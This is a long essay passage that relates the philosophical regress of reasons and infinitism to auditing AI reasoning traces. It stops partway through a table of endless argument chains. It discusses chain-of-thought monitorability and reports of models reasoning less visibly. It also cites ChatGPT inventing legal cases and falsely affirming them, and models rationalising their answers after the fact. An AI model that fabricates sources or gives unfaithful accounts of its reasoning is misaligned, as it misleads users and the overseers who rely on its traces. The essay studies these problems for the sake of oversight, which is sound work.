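# Can an AI system's stated reasoning be audited as an endless chain of reasons, and where must the audit stop?

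## What is the regress of reasons, and what does it mean to audit a reasoning trace?

The regress of reasons is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Someone who makes a claim can usually give a reason for it. But the reason is itself a claim, so a listener can ask for a reason for it too, and so on. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what, if anything, can properly end the questioning. Infinitism is the view that justification needs a series of reasons that neither ends nor repeats.

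The problem now also arises in practice, because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, often write out their working before they answer. People read this working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, to decide whether to rely on the answer. Auditing a trace means checking whether it supports the answer and whether the answer actually depends on it. The auditor can be a person or another program, and the answer being checked is called the target claim. An auditor who asks "and why should I accept that?" starts a regress and will have to stop somewhere.

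Suppose a haulier asks a model whether a loaded truck may cross a bridge. The model writes that the empty truck weighs 12 tonnes and the load 24, that 12 + 24 = 36, that the bridge is rated for 40 tonnes, and that 36 is less than 40. It answers that the truck may cross.

### Where a chain of reasons can go

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic of the second or third century CE, gave the problem its classic form in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. He lists five "modes", patterns of argument for suspending judgement, which the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius credits to an earlier sceptic named Agrippa. Two of the modes raise a dispute by pointing out that people disagree and that things appear differently to different observers. The other three apply when an opponent tries to defend a claim. Either each proof needs a further proof, without end, or the opponent supports the claim with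 something that depends on it, or the opponent assumes something without arguing for it. Sextus thought that none of these settled the dispute. An endless series has no starting point, a circular argument assumes what is in dispute, and an assumption is no better than its opposite, which anyone can assume just as freely.

An auditor who asks why the bridge's 40-tonne rating should be believed might be told that a sign at the approach gives that figure. The road authority put up the sign after an engineer inspected the bridge. The engineer relied on strength tests of the steel, and those tests relied on the laboratory's calibration of its testing machine. The auditor can ask for a reason to trust the calibration too, and if every reason needs another, the chain is endless. If the auditor asks why the inspection report is reliable and is told that its figure matches the sign, the chain is circular.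 If the answer is "road signs are right, leave it there", the chain stops at an assumption. Wherever the questioning stops, the last reason given is the chain's ground.

There are four main responses to Sextus, and they differ over which of these branches, if any, can carry justification.

Foundationalists hold that chains of reasons end in basic beliefs, which differ from assumptions because something other than a further reason justifies them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* includes among the candidates beliefs that merely report a sensation or a memory and beliefs that come from a reliable faculty. In the bridge example, "I am looking at a sign that reads 40" might be a basic belief. Descartes's "I am, I exist" is the most famous candidate. Hume thought that reasons must end in some fact present to the memory or the senses.

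Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by belonging to a set whose members support one another. A few seem to accept a circle of reasons. The more common version, holistic coherentism, treats justification as a property of the whole set, with no chain of reasons. The sign, the inspection report, the map of approved lorry routes and the 38-tonne trucks that cross every morning all fit together, and the belief about the rating is justified because it fits with them.

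Infinitists, who remain a minority among philosophers, hold that justification needs an endless, non-repeating series of available reasons. An available reason is one that a thinker could give if asked, whether or not anyone has stated it. Infinitists accept that every chain anyone has actually recited comes to an end, but they deny that its last reason is immune to further legitimate challenge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle knew the view and rejected it, Paul Moser used the name "epistemic infinitism" in 1984 while also rejecting it, and sustained defence began only with Peter Klein's articles from 1998 on.

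Sceptics about justification accept Sextus's three branches and conclude that none of them justifies a belief. Sextus himself recommended suspending judgement, which for the haulier would mean not sending the truck.

An infinite regress is not automatically a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines one as a series with a first member and no last, in which each member leads to or generates the next. The natural numbers form such a series, since every number has a successor, and few people find that worrying. A series of events in which every event has an earlier cause is more troubling, because the Big Bang gives us independent grounds for thinking that past time is finite. So whether an endless series counts against a theory depends on what else we know about the things in it. In the bridge example, the auditor has perhaps an afternoon. It would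 be harmless for there to be infinitely many reasons to trust the rating, but nobody could fulfil a duty to check them all before the truck moves.

### What an auditor gets to read

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, computing each one from the prompt and the tokens already written. A reasoning model writes out its working before the answer, so the working becomes part of the input from which it computes the answer. This working is usually less orderly than a proof. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes Claude restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. Before checking the reasoning, an auditor must therefore work out which lines support the answer and which record dead ends.

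The auditor may also be reading something other than the model's working. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four tiers of access. The first is the model's internal computation, the numerical activity that researchers can record and alter if they have the model's files. The second is the raw trace, which is the reasoning tokens as the model generated them. The third is a processed trace, such as a summary that the provider releases in place of the raw text. The fourth is the explanation in the reply to the user. Each step away from the internal computation can lose information or add distortion. A summary, for example, may leave out hedging, backtracking and self-correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

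Suppose the haulier had uploaded a photograph of the sign. The raw trace might contain the line "the first digit is blurred, 40 or possibly 30, probably 40". A summary might reduce this to "the bridge is rated for 40 tonnes". The reply to the haulier might be "Yes, at 36 tonnes you are within the limit". One run of the model could produce all three, but an auditor would learn that the rating was a guess only from the raw trace.

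In 2026 most customers of the largest American providers get, at best, a summary of the model's reasoning. No setting in Anthropic's interface returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest Claude models they must opt in to see it. Anthropic says that summaries keep the key ideas while "preventing misuse". On several recent models, asking Claude to set out its internal reasoning in the reply may trigger a refusal. The policy used to be looser. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and customers of the Claude 4 models could get it by contacting their account team.

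OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning tokens. It offers summaries on request, but some customers must first verify their organisation. Google's models return only the final output by default, though developers can switch on "thought summaries", according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Google charges for the full thoughts even though its interface returns only the summary. All three companies also give customers encrypted reasoning data to send back in later turns of a conversation, so an outside auditor can hold the relevant record and be unable to read it.

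The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, returns the chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer in its *Thinking Mode*. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, a researcher can run the model locally and also study its internal computation, as Li and colleagues did with DeepSeek-14B.

Even a raw trace covers only the reasoning that the model puts into words, and that share may be shrinking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed the change to a technique that also improved the model's performance. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI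 (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

### Three ways to challenge the answer about the bridge

The most obvious challenge is to a premise, such as whether the rating is really 40 tonnes or the load really 24. The auditor checks these figures against sources outside the trace, such as the sign, the inspection report or a weighbridge ticket. Each of these is a reason that someone can question in turn, which is the familiar form of the regress. Here the trace is useful mostly as a list of what to look up, so a summary that states a guess as fact does damage by removing the item the auditor most needed to check.

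An auditor can also accept every premise and challenge an inference. Suppose the auditor accepts that the truck weighs 36 tonnes and the rating is 40. The crossing may still be unsafe if the rating assumes one vehicle at a time and a second truck is already on the span, or if most of the load sits over the rear axle and exceeds a separate per-axle limit. The model's trace goes from "36 is less than 40" to "the truck may cross" without stating the rule that connects them. If the auditor makes the model state that rule, for example as "any vehicle lighter than the rating may cross safely", it becomes another premise, open to the same questions as the rating. An inference challenge can therefore start a regress just as a premise challenge can.

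Some bad inferences are harder to see. Li and colleagues describe a model that analysed a C program for security flaws. In C, a null character marks the end of a piece of text. The model claimed that null characters buried inside the text would make the program count too few letters, reserve too little memory, and then overflow that memory when it copied the text. The model was right that the counting function stops at the first null character, but the copying functions stop there too, so the overflow doesn't follow. For a text of length n, the program needs room for two copies and an end mark, 2n + 1 bytes, which is what it reserves. A panel of language models asked to judge the analysis accepted it unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it.

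The remaining challenge concerns basing, the relation between the answer and the reasons for which the model actually gave it. Did the model say yes because 36 is less than 40? Suppose the haulier's message had ended with "my boss says it's fine", and the model would have agreed with the boss whatever the figures were. The premises could then be true and the inference good, but the arithmetic would have had no effect on the answer. One simple test is to raise the load to 34 tonnes, which brings the total to 46, and ask again. If the model still says yes, the weights were not deciding the answer. If it switches to no, the weights made a difference, but the auditor still doesn't know whether they did so through the steps in the trace.

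A person who is asked "is that really why you think so?" may know the answer. When an auditor asks a language model the same question, the reply is more generated text, and the auditor can ask whether that text, too, reflects what went on inside the model.

### Having good reasons and answering because of them

Epistemologists use two terms to distinguish the basing challenge from the others. A claim has propositional justification when there are good reasons for it, whether or not anyone believes it for those reasons. A belief has doxastic justification when someone holds it for good reasons. A driver who has weighed her truck and read the sign has good reasons to think that she may cross. If she ignores both and believes it because a coin came up heads, the claim still has propositional justification for her, but her belief lacks doxastic justification.

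An auditor can apply the distinction to the model's answer, as an epistemologist would to the driver's belief, without first settling whether language models have beliefs. The auditor asks whether there are good reasons for "the truck may cross" and whether the model gave that answer because of them. Premise and inference challenges bear on the first question, and the basing challenge bears on the second.

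Trace validity is whether the written steps form a correct derivation of the answer. It differs from propositional justification, as the bridge example shows. Suppose the model made up the 40-tonne figure and no sign or record supports it. The sum is right, 36 is less than 40, and the steps (with the missing rule filled in) lead correctly to the answer. The trace is valid, yet there is no good reason to send the truck across. Now suppose the figures are all well supported but the model writes 12 + 24 = 38. Since 38 is still less than 40, the model reaches the same answer, and there are good reasons for it, but the arithmetic error makes the trace invalid.

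A reasoning trace is faithful if its written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. For Li and colleagues, a step meets this standard only if the model's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding causally contributes to the output. For the line "12 + 24 = 36", something inside the model has to represent the total, and that representation has to help produce the "yes". Reading the trace more closely cannot establish either condition, so an auditor who has checked every figure and every step of the bridge trace has evidence about its validity but almost none about its faithfulness.

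Faithfulness doesn't make a trace's reasoning good, either. If the model writes "the boss says it's fine, so yes", and that is what produced its answer, the trace is faithful, but the haulier would still be foolish to drive onto the bridge because of it.

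## Why do infinitists say that no reason is the last one?

Peter Klein, a philosopher at Rutgers University, defends infinitism only for the knowledge of adults who examine their beliefs and try to keep only those worth keeping. Klein (2007), in *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning*, grants that people know many things for which they can give no reasons, and that dogs and small children know things too. A dog that can tell its owner's hand from a stranger's is a good detector of hands, and Klein counts that as knowledge. A driver who glances at the sign by the bridge and drives on may know that the rating is 40 tonnes in roughly the way the dog knows the hand. Klein's infinitism concerns what she would need if she stopped to consider whether she ought to believe it.

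### Questioning the last reason

Klein presents the argument as a conversation between Fred, a foundationalist, and Sally, a sceptic. Fred asserts something and Sally asks why he believes it. He gives a reason, she asks for a reason for that, and so on until Fred reaches a belief, b, that he considers basic. When Sally asks for a reason for b, Fred says b doesn't need one.

But Fred gave reasons at every earlier step, and if nothing sets b apart, he could just as well have stopped a step earlier or later. He therefore has to say that b has some property that makes it a proper place to stop. Klein calls this property F and lets foundationalists choose what it is. F might be that b reports Fred's own sensations, or that b is clear and distinct. For the driver, b might be "I am looking at a sign that reads 40", and F might be that the belief comes from good eyesight in daylight.

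Sally can agree that b has F and then ask whether beliefs with F are likely to be true. If Fred says no, he is basing everything else he has said on a belief that he doesn't expect to be true. If he says that such beliefs are as likely to be false as true, or that he doesn't know, he is hardly better off. If he says yes, he has given Sally a reason for b, namely that b has F and that beliefs with F are likely to be true. So b was not the last reason, and Sally can go on to ask why he thinks that b has F, or why he trusts beliefs that have it. Fred could also ignore her, but Klein, in *Infinitism*, thinks that someone who does this has missed the point of asking for reasons.

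Klein argues that Fred can't simply insist that b is basic and stop there. His example is a "Wednesday foundationalist", who treats every belief he acquires on a Wednesday as basic. One Wednesday he comes to believe that the number of stars is even, and he tells Sally that he needs no reason for it. Nobody holds such a view, and Klein thinks this is because nobody supposes that beliefs acquired on Wednesdays are especially likely to be true. Real foundationalists treat sensation reports or beliefs from reliable perception as basic because they think such beliefs are usually true. So they already have a reason to trust their basic beliefs, even if their theory doesn't require one.

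Klein (2005), in *Infinitism's Take on Justification, Knowledge, Certainty and Skepticism*, argues that we can ask for reasons even for beliefs about our own present experience, which look like the best candidates for a last reason. He says we can ask why people should be better at detecting facts about their own minds than facts about the world. In unusual circumstances, a woman who says that she seems to see red might wonder whether she is remembering correctly what seeing red is like. Klein claims only that such questions are legitimate and that a good answer would be one more reason.

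He uses the same question against holistic coherentists, for whom F is membership in a coherent set of beliefs. He asks whether beliefs that agree with one another are likely to be true. The sign, the inspection report and the map of lorry routes could all agree about the bridge because they contain the same old mistake. Following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, Klein calls this form of coherentism "one-step foundationalism", since it makes every belief in the set basic.

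The best-known objection to this line of argument, which Klein takes from William Alston, is that it confuses two levels. The driver may be justified in believing that the sign reads 40 just because her eyes work well, even if she has never considered whether they do. Whether she is justified in believing that they work well is a separate question. Klein accepts this for propositional justification, which concerns whether there are good reasons for a claim. In the 2007 paper he even allows that foundationalism may be the correct account of it. But he says the regress concerns doxastic justification, and so whether Fred is still entitled to his belief once he has heard and understood Sally's question.

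This concession weakens Klein's argument considerably. His dialogue shows that Fred can't defend b to Sally without saying something more, but many foundationalists never thought that b's justification depended on defending it to anyone. Klein calls the purest form of their view "austere reliabilism", which holds that a basic belief has all the support it needs if the right kind of process produced it. He objects that austere reliabilists ignore the intuition that started the regress, that a belief one can give reasons for is better than a belief one can't. A reliabilist who doesn't share that intuition won't be persuaded by the argument.

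### How a reason could add support before it has any

If every reason needs another, it is natural to wonder how any belief comes to have support at all. Klein thinks that the worry depends on two principles about "warrant", roughly the support that helps to make a true belief knowledge. Foundationalists rely on both:

- The Non-Originating Principle: reasoning by itself cannot produce warrant.
- The Inheritance Principle: reasoning can pass on to a belief, from other beliefs, the warrant it needs for knowledge.

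Anyone who accepts both will expect to find a foundation, because if reasoning only passes warrant along, some belief must have got its warrant in another way. Klein compares this to Aristotle's account of motion, in which moving things get their motion from other moving things and a first mover must start the process. Physicists gave up that account long ago, and Klein regrets that this didn't prompt epistemologists to reconsider their similar account of warrant.

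Klein says that the Non-Originating Principle is false. He argues that having a good reason for a belief gives it a type of warrant that the process behind the belief could not have supplied, however reliable that process is. He also calls the Inheritance Principle misleading at best. When someone offers a reason r for a belief b, b can gain a type of warrant that r lacks, because nobody has yet given a reason for r. So a person could know b without knowing r.

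Klein compares justification to a reputation. A newcomer to a town has no reputation for honesty and gets one by behaving honestly, without anyone having to pass it on to her. Klein thinks justifying a belief is also something people do, and that the justification grows as they do it.

Klein illustrates this with a murder case. Two people believe that a woman called Dunnit is the killer because her fingerprints are on the gun and she had a motive and an opportunity. One of them, whom Klein calls Objective, investigated the crime and can give reasons for each of these points. The other, Mr Subjective, can't say why he believes any of them. Klein thinks that Mr Subjective's belief is still partly justified, because everything he has to go on points to Dunnit.

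The case is persuasive if we imagine that Mr Subjective once learned about the fingerprints properly and then forgot how. But Klein also allows a history in which he dislikes Dunnit, overheard someone speculating about her, and doesn't realise that his beliefs came from this. In that version, his three reasons look more like details added to gossip, and it is much less obvious that they support his belief.

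Klein also thinks that the process of giving reasons can never be finished. A proposition can be completely justified for someone if a suitable endless series of reasons is available to her. But her belief in it can't be completely justified, because she would have to give every reason in the series and each takes time. Klein thinks she can still give enough reasons for knowledge, and that the context determines how many are enough. Each reason she adds improves her position, even though it brings her no nearer to the end of the series.

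Klein's account of certainty works in the same way. He calls a proposition p certain if it begins an infinite, non-repeating series in which each later member is a good reason for the one before it, and if there is no defeater, meaning a truth that would undermine any of those reasons if added to them. Every member of the series must then be true, because if one were false, its negation would be true and would defeat the support for it. Beliefs are only more or less certain. Someone who identifies an oak by its leaves, bark, limbs and roots may be certain enough for most purposes, but a questioner can always raise the standard, for example by asking whether she is good at recognising leaf patterns.

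### Degrees of justification and unlimited questions

Jeremy Fantl, another defender of infinitism, argues from two features he thinks justification has. It comes in degrees, and it can be complete, meaning that no higher degree is possible. As Turri presents the argument in *Foundationalism for Modest Infinitists*, infinitists can explain degrees by the length of a series of reasons, since a longer series gives more justification, other things being equal. Complete justification takes more than one infinite series. For every possible challenge to the claim, to any reason supporting it, or to any inference between them, the person must have a further infinite series in reply.

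Fantl argues that foundationalists can't explain both features. Some hold that a basic belief such as "I am thinking" is justified simply by being true. But truth doesn't come in degrees, so it can't explain why some beliefs are better justified than others. Others appeal to a property such as reliability, and might say that a belief is completely justified when it rests on a perfectly reliable foundation. But if the believer then learned that her foundation was perfectly reliable, her position would seem to improve, so her justification wasn't complete before.

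Turri offers foundationalists four possible replies. They can adopt a logic in which truth comes in degrees, or say that what varies is how fully a person is aware of the foundation's truth. They can identify complete justification with having infinitely many separate justifications for full belief. Or they can distinguish how strongly someone believes something from how easily she might stop believing it. This last distinction seems the most natural answer to Fantl's point about reliability. If an optician tells the driver that her eyesight is perfect, she need not believe more strongly that the sign reads 40, but she should be harder to persuade otherwise.

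The requirement of completeness is also open to question. Fantl accepts that, on this definition, nobody is ever completely justified in believing anything. But Turri points out that people seem to be justified in being absolutely certain that they exist. Even a successful argument from degrees need not rule out foundations, because some versions of infinitism are consistent with foundationalism, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic infinitism* (2018).

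Scott Aikin, who wrote that entry, starts his own argument from the idea that knowledge is a "reflective success", something a person achieves by thinking carefully. He argues that someone who knows a thing can properly answer all questions about her belief and her reasons for it. There is no limit to the questions, and she can't answer them by going in a circle, so she needs an unlimited supply of answers.

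The difficulty is that some requests for reasons seem misplaced. If a man says he has a headache, a listener who asks for his evidence seems to have misunderstood him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the infinitist reply that a careful thinker should at least be able to say whether his concept of a headache is fit for detecting the truth about headaches. The same goes for the concept of addition and the belief that 2 + 2 = 4. This standard is demanding, and people constantly credit one another with knowledge that would not meet it. Infinitists have to say that people do so carelessly, or for practical reasons that have little to do with whether the claim to knowledge is literally true. Readers who think the man obviously knows he has a headache will probably reject Aikin's "all questions" instead.

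### Where does the support come from?

Carl Ginet, a foundationalist, thinks infinitism has a deeper problem. He argues that inference can only transfer justification from premises to a conclusion, so if there is any justification, some of it must come from something other than inference. Jonathan Dancy similarly argues that inferring A from B and C shows only that A is justified if B and C are. The bridge's rating is justified if the inspection report is, the report is justified if the strength tests are, and the tests are justified if the laboratory calibrated its machine properly. A longer chain adds more conditions, and on Dancy's view an endless one would never show that anything is justified outright.

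Klein replies that both philosophers are assuming the foundationalist picture, in which some proposition must have justification first and pass it on, as an owner passes on property. An infinitist thinks that a proposition's justification emerges from the whole endless series of reasons behind it, and that no member of the series had it first. This is a fair reply to Ginet, who states the Non-Originating Principle in the quoted passage without arguing for it. But Klein still has to explain why citing a reason that has nothing behind it would help justify a belief.

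An anonymous reviewer of Klein's *Infinitism* chapter described someone who bases a belief B on a reason R1, although no reliable process produced her belief in R1 and she has no reason to think R1 is likely to be true. The reviewer asked whether B gains any warrant, thought it completely implausible to say yes, and expected Klein to say no, which would have conceded the Non-Originating Principle. Klein says yes. He agrees that R1 has no warrant to transfer, but he thinks that finding and citing R1 creates some warrant for B. B still isn't knowledge, because the unreliable origin of R1 is a defeater and because B lacks the support that comes from a reliable process.

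This is hard to accept. Imagine a driver who believes that a bridge will hold her truck because it is rated at 40 tonnes, and who believes it has that rating because she had a dream about it. Klein has to say that her belief about the bridge is a little better supported than it would be if she had no reason at all. The same goes for the Wednesday foundationalist. If he argues that the number of stars can't be a large prime because it is even, his conclusion gains some warrant from a belief that Klein had held up as silly.

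Klein reduces the problem by saying that B's warrant diminishes when the believer can't say why R1 is likely to be true, though she remains "a bit better off" than with no reason. In the 2007 paper he is stricter, saying that if the inquiry calls for another reason and none is available, the original belief loses the doxastic justification it had gained. The stricter position handles the dream and Wednesday cases, but it makes the value of each reason depend on whether there is another behind it, which is close to what Dancy said. The more lenient position preserves Klein's claim that reasoning creates warrant, but it lets worthless reasons create a little warrant too. Michael Bergmann has argued that infinitism is really an arbitrary foundationalism. Fumerton, in *Infinitism*, a chapter that shares its title with Klein's, argues that Klein has explained what makes a belief defensible and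 not what makes it justified.

### Can a foundationalist do the same?

In *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, Turri instead grants Klein's assumptions for the sake of argument. Klein's test for a theory is whether someone who practises it can use reasoning to make a doubted claim more credible. Turri imagines Fran, a foundationalist, who says that a tree on a golf course is an elm. When Dan doubts this, Fran says that the tree has the leaves of an elm, describes their shape and texture, and keeps giving reasons until she reaches a belief she regards as basic.

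Turri uses Klein's own reply to Sextus's complaint about the missing starting point to argue that Fran has made her claim more credible. Klein had said that reasoning starts from doubt, and that warrant increases because each new reason takes us further from the doubted claim, not because it brings us closer to a basic belief. Every reason Fran gave took her further from her doubted claim. If that distance is what increases warrant, her claim gained credibility at each step and doesn't lose it because she eventually stops. Klein could insist that reasons help only when the series is infinite, but he would be assuming what he was trying to prove.

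An infinitist might answer that Fran's stopping makes her dogmatic. Klein defines dogmatism as accepting beliefs beyond what one's reasons justify, and he considers it an advantage of infinitism that infinitists never regard a matter as closed. Turri replies that Fran needn't regard it as closed either. She can think that her basic belief is justified without a further reason and still be willing to look for one when Dan asks.

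For Klein, this would mean that Fran had stopped being a foundationalist, since he takes foundationalists to believe that some beliefs are immune to further questioning. Turri doubts that they need to believe this. A foundationalist can hold that something other than reasons, such as perception, supports some beliefs, and still allow people to ask for further reasons. Sally's question about F is a good argument against treating any belief as beyond question, but it does little to show that perception gives a belief no support until someone reasons about it.

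Turri's last example combines an endless series of reasons with a foundation. Fran sees that it is 2:05 and says that it is past 2:00. When Dan asks why she thinks so, she says that it is past 2:04. He keeps asking, and she answers that it is past 2:04:30, then past 2:04:45, and so on. Each answer halves the time remaining before 2:05, so after n halvings her reason is that it is later than 60/2ⁿ seconds before 2:05. She can continue forever without repeating herself, and each reason entails the one before it. A foundationalist can explain that she is justified in believing all of them because she can see that it is 2:05. If Dan suspects that she has misread the time, further halving won't give him any reason to trust her eyes.

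## Can a model always give another reason, and would it count?

An auditor can draw a reasoning trace as a graph, with a dot for each statement and an arrow from it to any other it helps to support. In the bridge trace, arrows run from the truck's empty weight and its load to the total of 36 tonnes. Arrows also run from the total and the 40-tonne rating to the comparison between them, and from the comparison to the answer. No arrow points to the starting figures of 12, 24 and 40, because the model gave no reason for them.

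Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, proves that every such drawing with at least one dot contains a dot that no arrow points to, a circle of arrows, or an endless path that never visits the same dot twice. This is because a walk backwards along the arrows from any dot must reach a dot that no arrow points to, return to a dot it has already visited, or go on to new dots forever. (Miao's proof instead starts from the longest path, which an infinite drawing may not have even if all its paths are finite. The backwards walk avoids this problem.) If the arrows stand for justification, the three cases are Sextus's assumption, circle and endless series.

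A trace of 500 statements can't contain an endless path of distinct statements, since a backwards walk from the answer must stop or repeat a statement within 500 steps. Every written trace therefore contains an unsupported statement or a circle, however good the reasoning is, so an auditor can't fault a trace just for having one. The theorem also doesn't show that an unsupported statement is a foundation in the philosophers' sense, because the arrows record only the support that the model wrote down. The haulier may have taken the 12 tonnes from a weighbridge ticket, while the 40 may be a guess, but the two look the same on the graph.

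Infinitists can accept all of this, because they never claimed that anyone recites an endless chain of reasons. If their view applies to a language model at all, it applies to the reasons the model could give next. An auditor can always type "why?" again, and the model will usually answer. It is harder to say what "could give" means and whether the answers are worth having.

### Finite minds and limited context

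Aristotle objected that nobody can get to the end of an infinite series. In modern versions of this finite mind objection, an endless chain of reasons would require a person to hold infinitely many beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Williams, who wrote in 1981 that only God could do that, and that God is surely not the only one with justified beliefs.

Klein replies that the reasons need only be available. In 1999 he counted a reason as available if a person is disposed to believe it, or is disposed to acquire that disposition. He later required an "epistemically credible way" for the person to come to believe it, given how she currently forms beliefs. He compared available reasons to money in a bank account, which its owner can legally withdraw even if she doesn't know it is there. A driver may never have thought about how the laboratory calibrated its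 testing machine. A reason to trust the calibration might still be available to her if she would look up the certificate when asked.

Podlaskowski and Smith (2011), in *Infinitism And Epistemic Normativity*, grant that a person might have infinitely many reasons available, like money in a bank account, but they doubt that a finite person could withdraw them all. One withdrawal from a bank is much like another, whereas a reason supports a belief only at the right place in the series, after all the reasons that lead to it. A person couldn't cite most of an infinite series in her lifetime, and she has no dispositions to act after she is dead. Well before then, she is more likely to guess or get bored than to give the correct next reason. They add that if people can't even in principle do what infinitism requires, nobody is ever to blame for believing anything without justification, which they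 find unacceptable.

Turri, in *Infinitism, finitude and normativity*, answers that a person can be disposed to do something in circumstances that never arise. For example, he is disposed to cheer if someone finds a cure for AIDS, even if that happens after his death. Someone who would probably make a mistake may also still have the right disposition, just as a voter who leans towards Clinton can still have some inclination to choose Obama. Turri adds that people might in principle live forever.

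His best example is counting. Someone who is counting by ones and has just said "one thousand" is disposed to say "one thousand and one", and the same seems true for every number, however large. So a finite person can have infinitely many dispositions, in the right order. Podlaskowski and Smith (2014) disagree in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, citing their own rejoinder that people lack such dispositions in any sense an infinitist should accept. They had already objected to appealing to idealised versions of ourselves with unlimited time and memory, because the regress is a problem for finite thinkers.

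A computer might be able to generate reasons the way we generate numbers when counting, by using a method that always gives the next one. Choi (2026) points out in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that a finite rulebook can answer every possible multiplication question if it contains a method, but not if it contains only a table of answers. But an adding circuit built for numbers of a certain length needs more hardware to handle longer ones. Similarly, a language model may have learned a method for continuing a series, but its context window limits how much text it can take into account at once.

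This limit rules out an endless series more firmly than a short life does. Suppose that the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and that each reason is at most 1,000 tokens long. There are then about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible reasons, so an endless series would have to repeat some wording. To avoid this, the reasons would have to keep getting longer, as the names of numbers do, and eventually they wouldn't fit. However, the same words can make a new claim each time. "My last answer came from a reliable source" is about a different answer whenever the model writes it. A model that wrote this forever would meet the requirement not to repeat a reason, but it would give the auditor no useful information.

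Turri could say that the model is disposed to give the longer reasons if it has a larger context window. This seems less natural than the cheering case, because the window's size is part of the system's design, and changing it would arguably make a different system.

No audit will ever run long enough for this to matter, but the context window causes trouble much sooner. A model needs to see the latest reason to answer the next "why?", and it needs to know which reasons it has already used to avoid arguing in a circle. Once the start of a long conversation has dropped out of the window, the model might defend the strength tests by citing the road sign it began with. It couldn't check for the repetition, though an auditor with the full transcript could. Turri's reply doesn't help with this practical version of the worry about order. The auditor needs the next reason to be good, and a model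 can have some disposition to give a good reason while being more likely to guess.

Infinitists also lack good examples. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics point out that no real conversation calls for more than about ten reasons, so nobody has produced an ordinary belief whose chain of reasons looks endless. Turri's clock series, in which each reason halves the time left before 2:05, is endless, but he offered it in support of foundationalism. Carl Ginet thinks we could make sense of an endless chain of available reasons only if we had a general method, such as an algorithm, for making each link, and he doubts that there is one. The clock series and counting do have such a method, which makes them easy to continue but also means that their later members would give an auditor no new information.

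### Was the reason available before anyone asked?

Suppose the haulier's model has already answered "yes, the truck may cross". The auditor then asks why the sign is trustworthy, and the model replies that the road authority inspects its signs every year. Was that reason available to the model when it said the truck may cross?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) casts doubt on whether another reason from the model would count. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier output, the process that generates the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model". The model does not inspect the process that led to the first output, and Sarkar argues that if it has no access to facts about that process, its explanation can't reflect them. He thinks this holds even when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt.

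This argument concerns why the model gave its answer, whereas Klein's available reasons are reasons for thinking the answer is true. People often think of a good reason for an old belief only after someone asks, and Klein's comparison with a bank account allows for that. The case for a model is even clearer in one respect, because its weights normally stay the same throughout a conversation, so any tendency to mention the yearly inspections when asked was there from the start. The exception is a model that searches the web between the two questions and finds a reason it could not otherwise have given.

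But by that standard everything a model would say if asked is available, including things that are false. Sarkar recounts the case of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and could be found in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. This reply was a further reason, relevant and in the right place, and ChatGPT's tendency to produce it presumably existed before the lawyer asked. But ChatGPT had no credible way of arriving at it, such as looking in the databases. Klein's definition therefore has to rely on the word "credible" to exclude many of the reasons a model would give.

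Some reasons may become available only because the model has already answered. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark, tests whether models can revise a conclusion when they get new information, such as learning that a bird they concluded could fly is a penguin. In the usual order, a model first says whether the conclusion still holds and then says what effect the new information had, for example that it weakened the conclusion. When researchers reversed the two questions for six models, most of them became less accurate about the effect. The researchers conclude that a substantial part of the original accuracy was after-the-fact rationalisation, since a model that has just said "no" needs little further reasoning to say "weakened". A more charitable reading is that inferring "weakened" from "no" is good reasoning. Even then, the answer supports the explanation, so an auditor who took the explanation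 as support for the answer would be mistaken about which supports which.

Availability can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence. Klein says that a reason justifies someone's belief only if they cite it. Podlaskowski and Smith imagine David, who believes that it won't rain both because he has read the forecast and because he has looked outside. He is good at judging the weather by looking, but he is too lazy to work out why that makes looking outside a good reason, so he would never cite it. They argue that Klein has to say that looking outside adds nothing to David's justification, which seems wrong. Similarly, if a provider sets up a model to refuse requests for its reasoning, the model can't cite its reasons, but that doesn't make the truck any less safe on the bridge.

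### Endless reasons for a claim and for its denial

A further objection applies even to a model that could give reasons forever, with every reason available in advance. An endless chain of reasons can be constructed for any claim P, and another just like it for the denial of P. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the start of both. In the table, & means "and", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

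| Link | For P | Against P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q & (Q → P) | Q & (Q → ¬P) |
| 2 | R & (R → (Q & (Q → P))) | R & (R → (Q & (Q → ¬P))) |
| 3 | S & (S → (R & (R → (Q & (Q → P))))) | S & (S → (R & (R → (Q & (Q → ¬P))))) |

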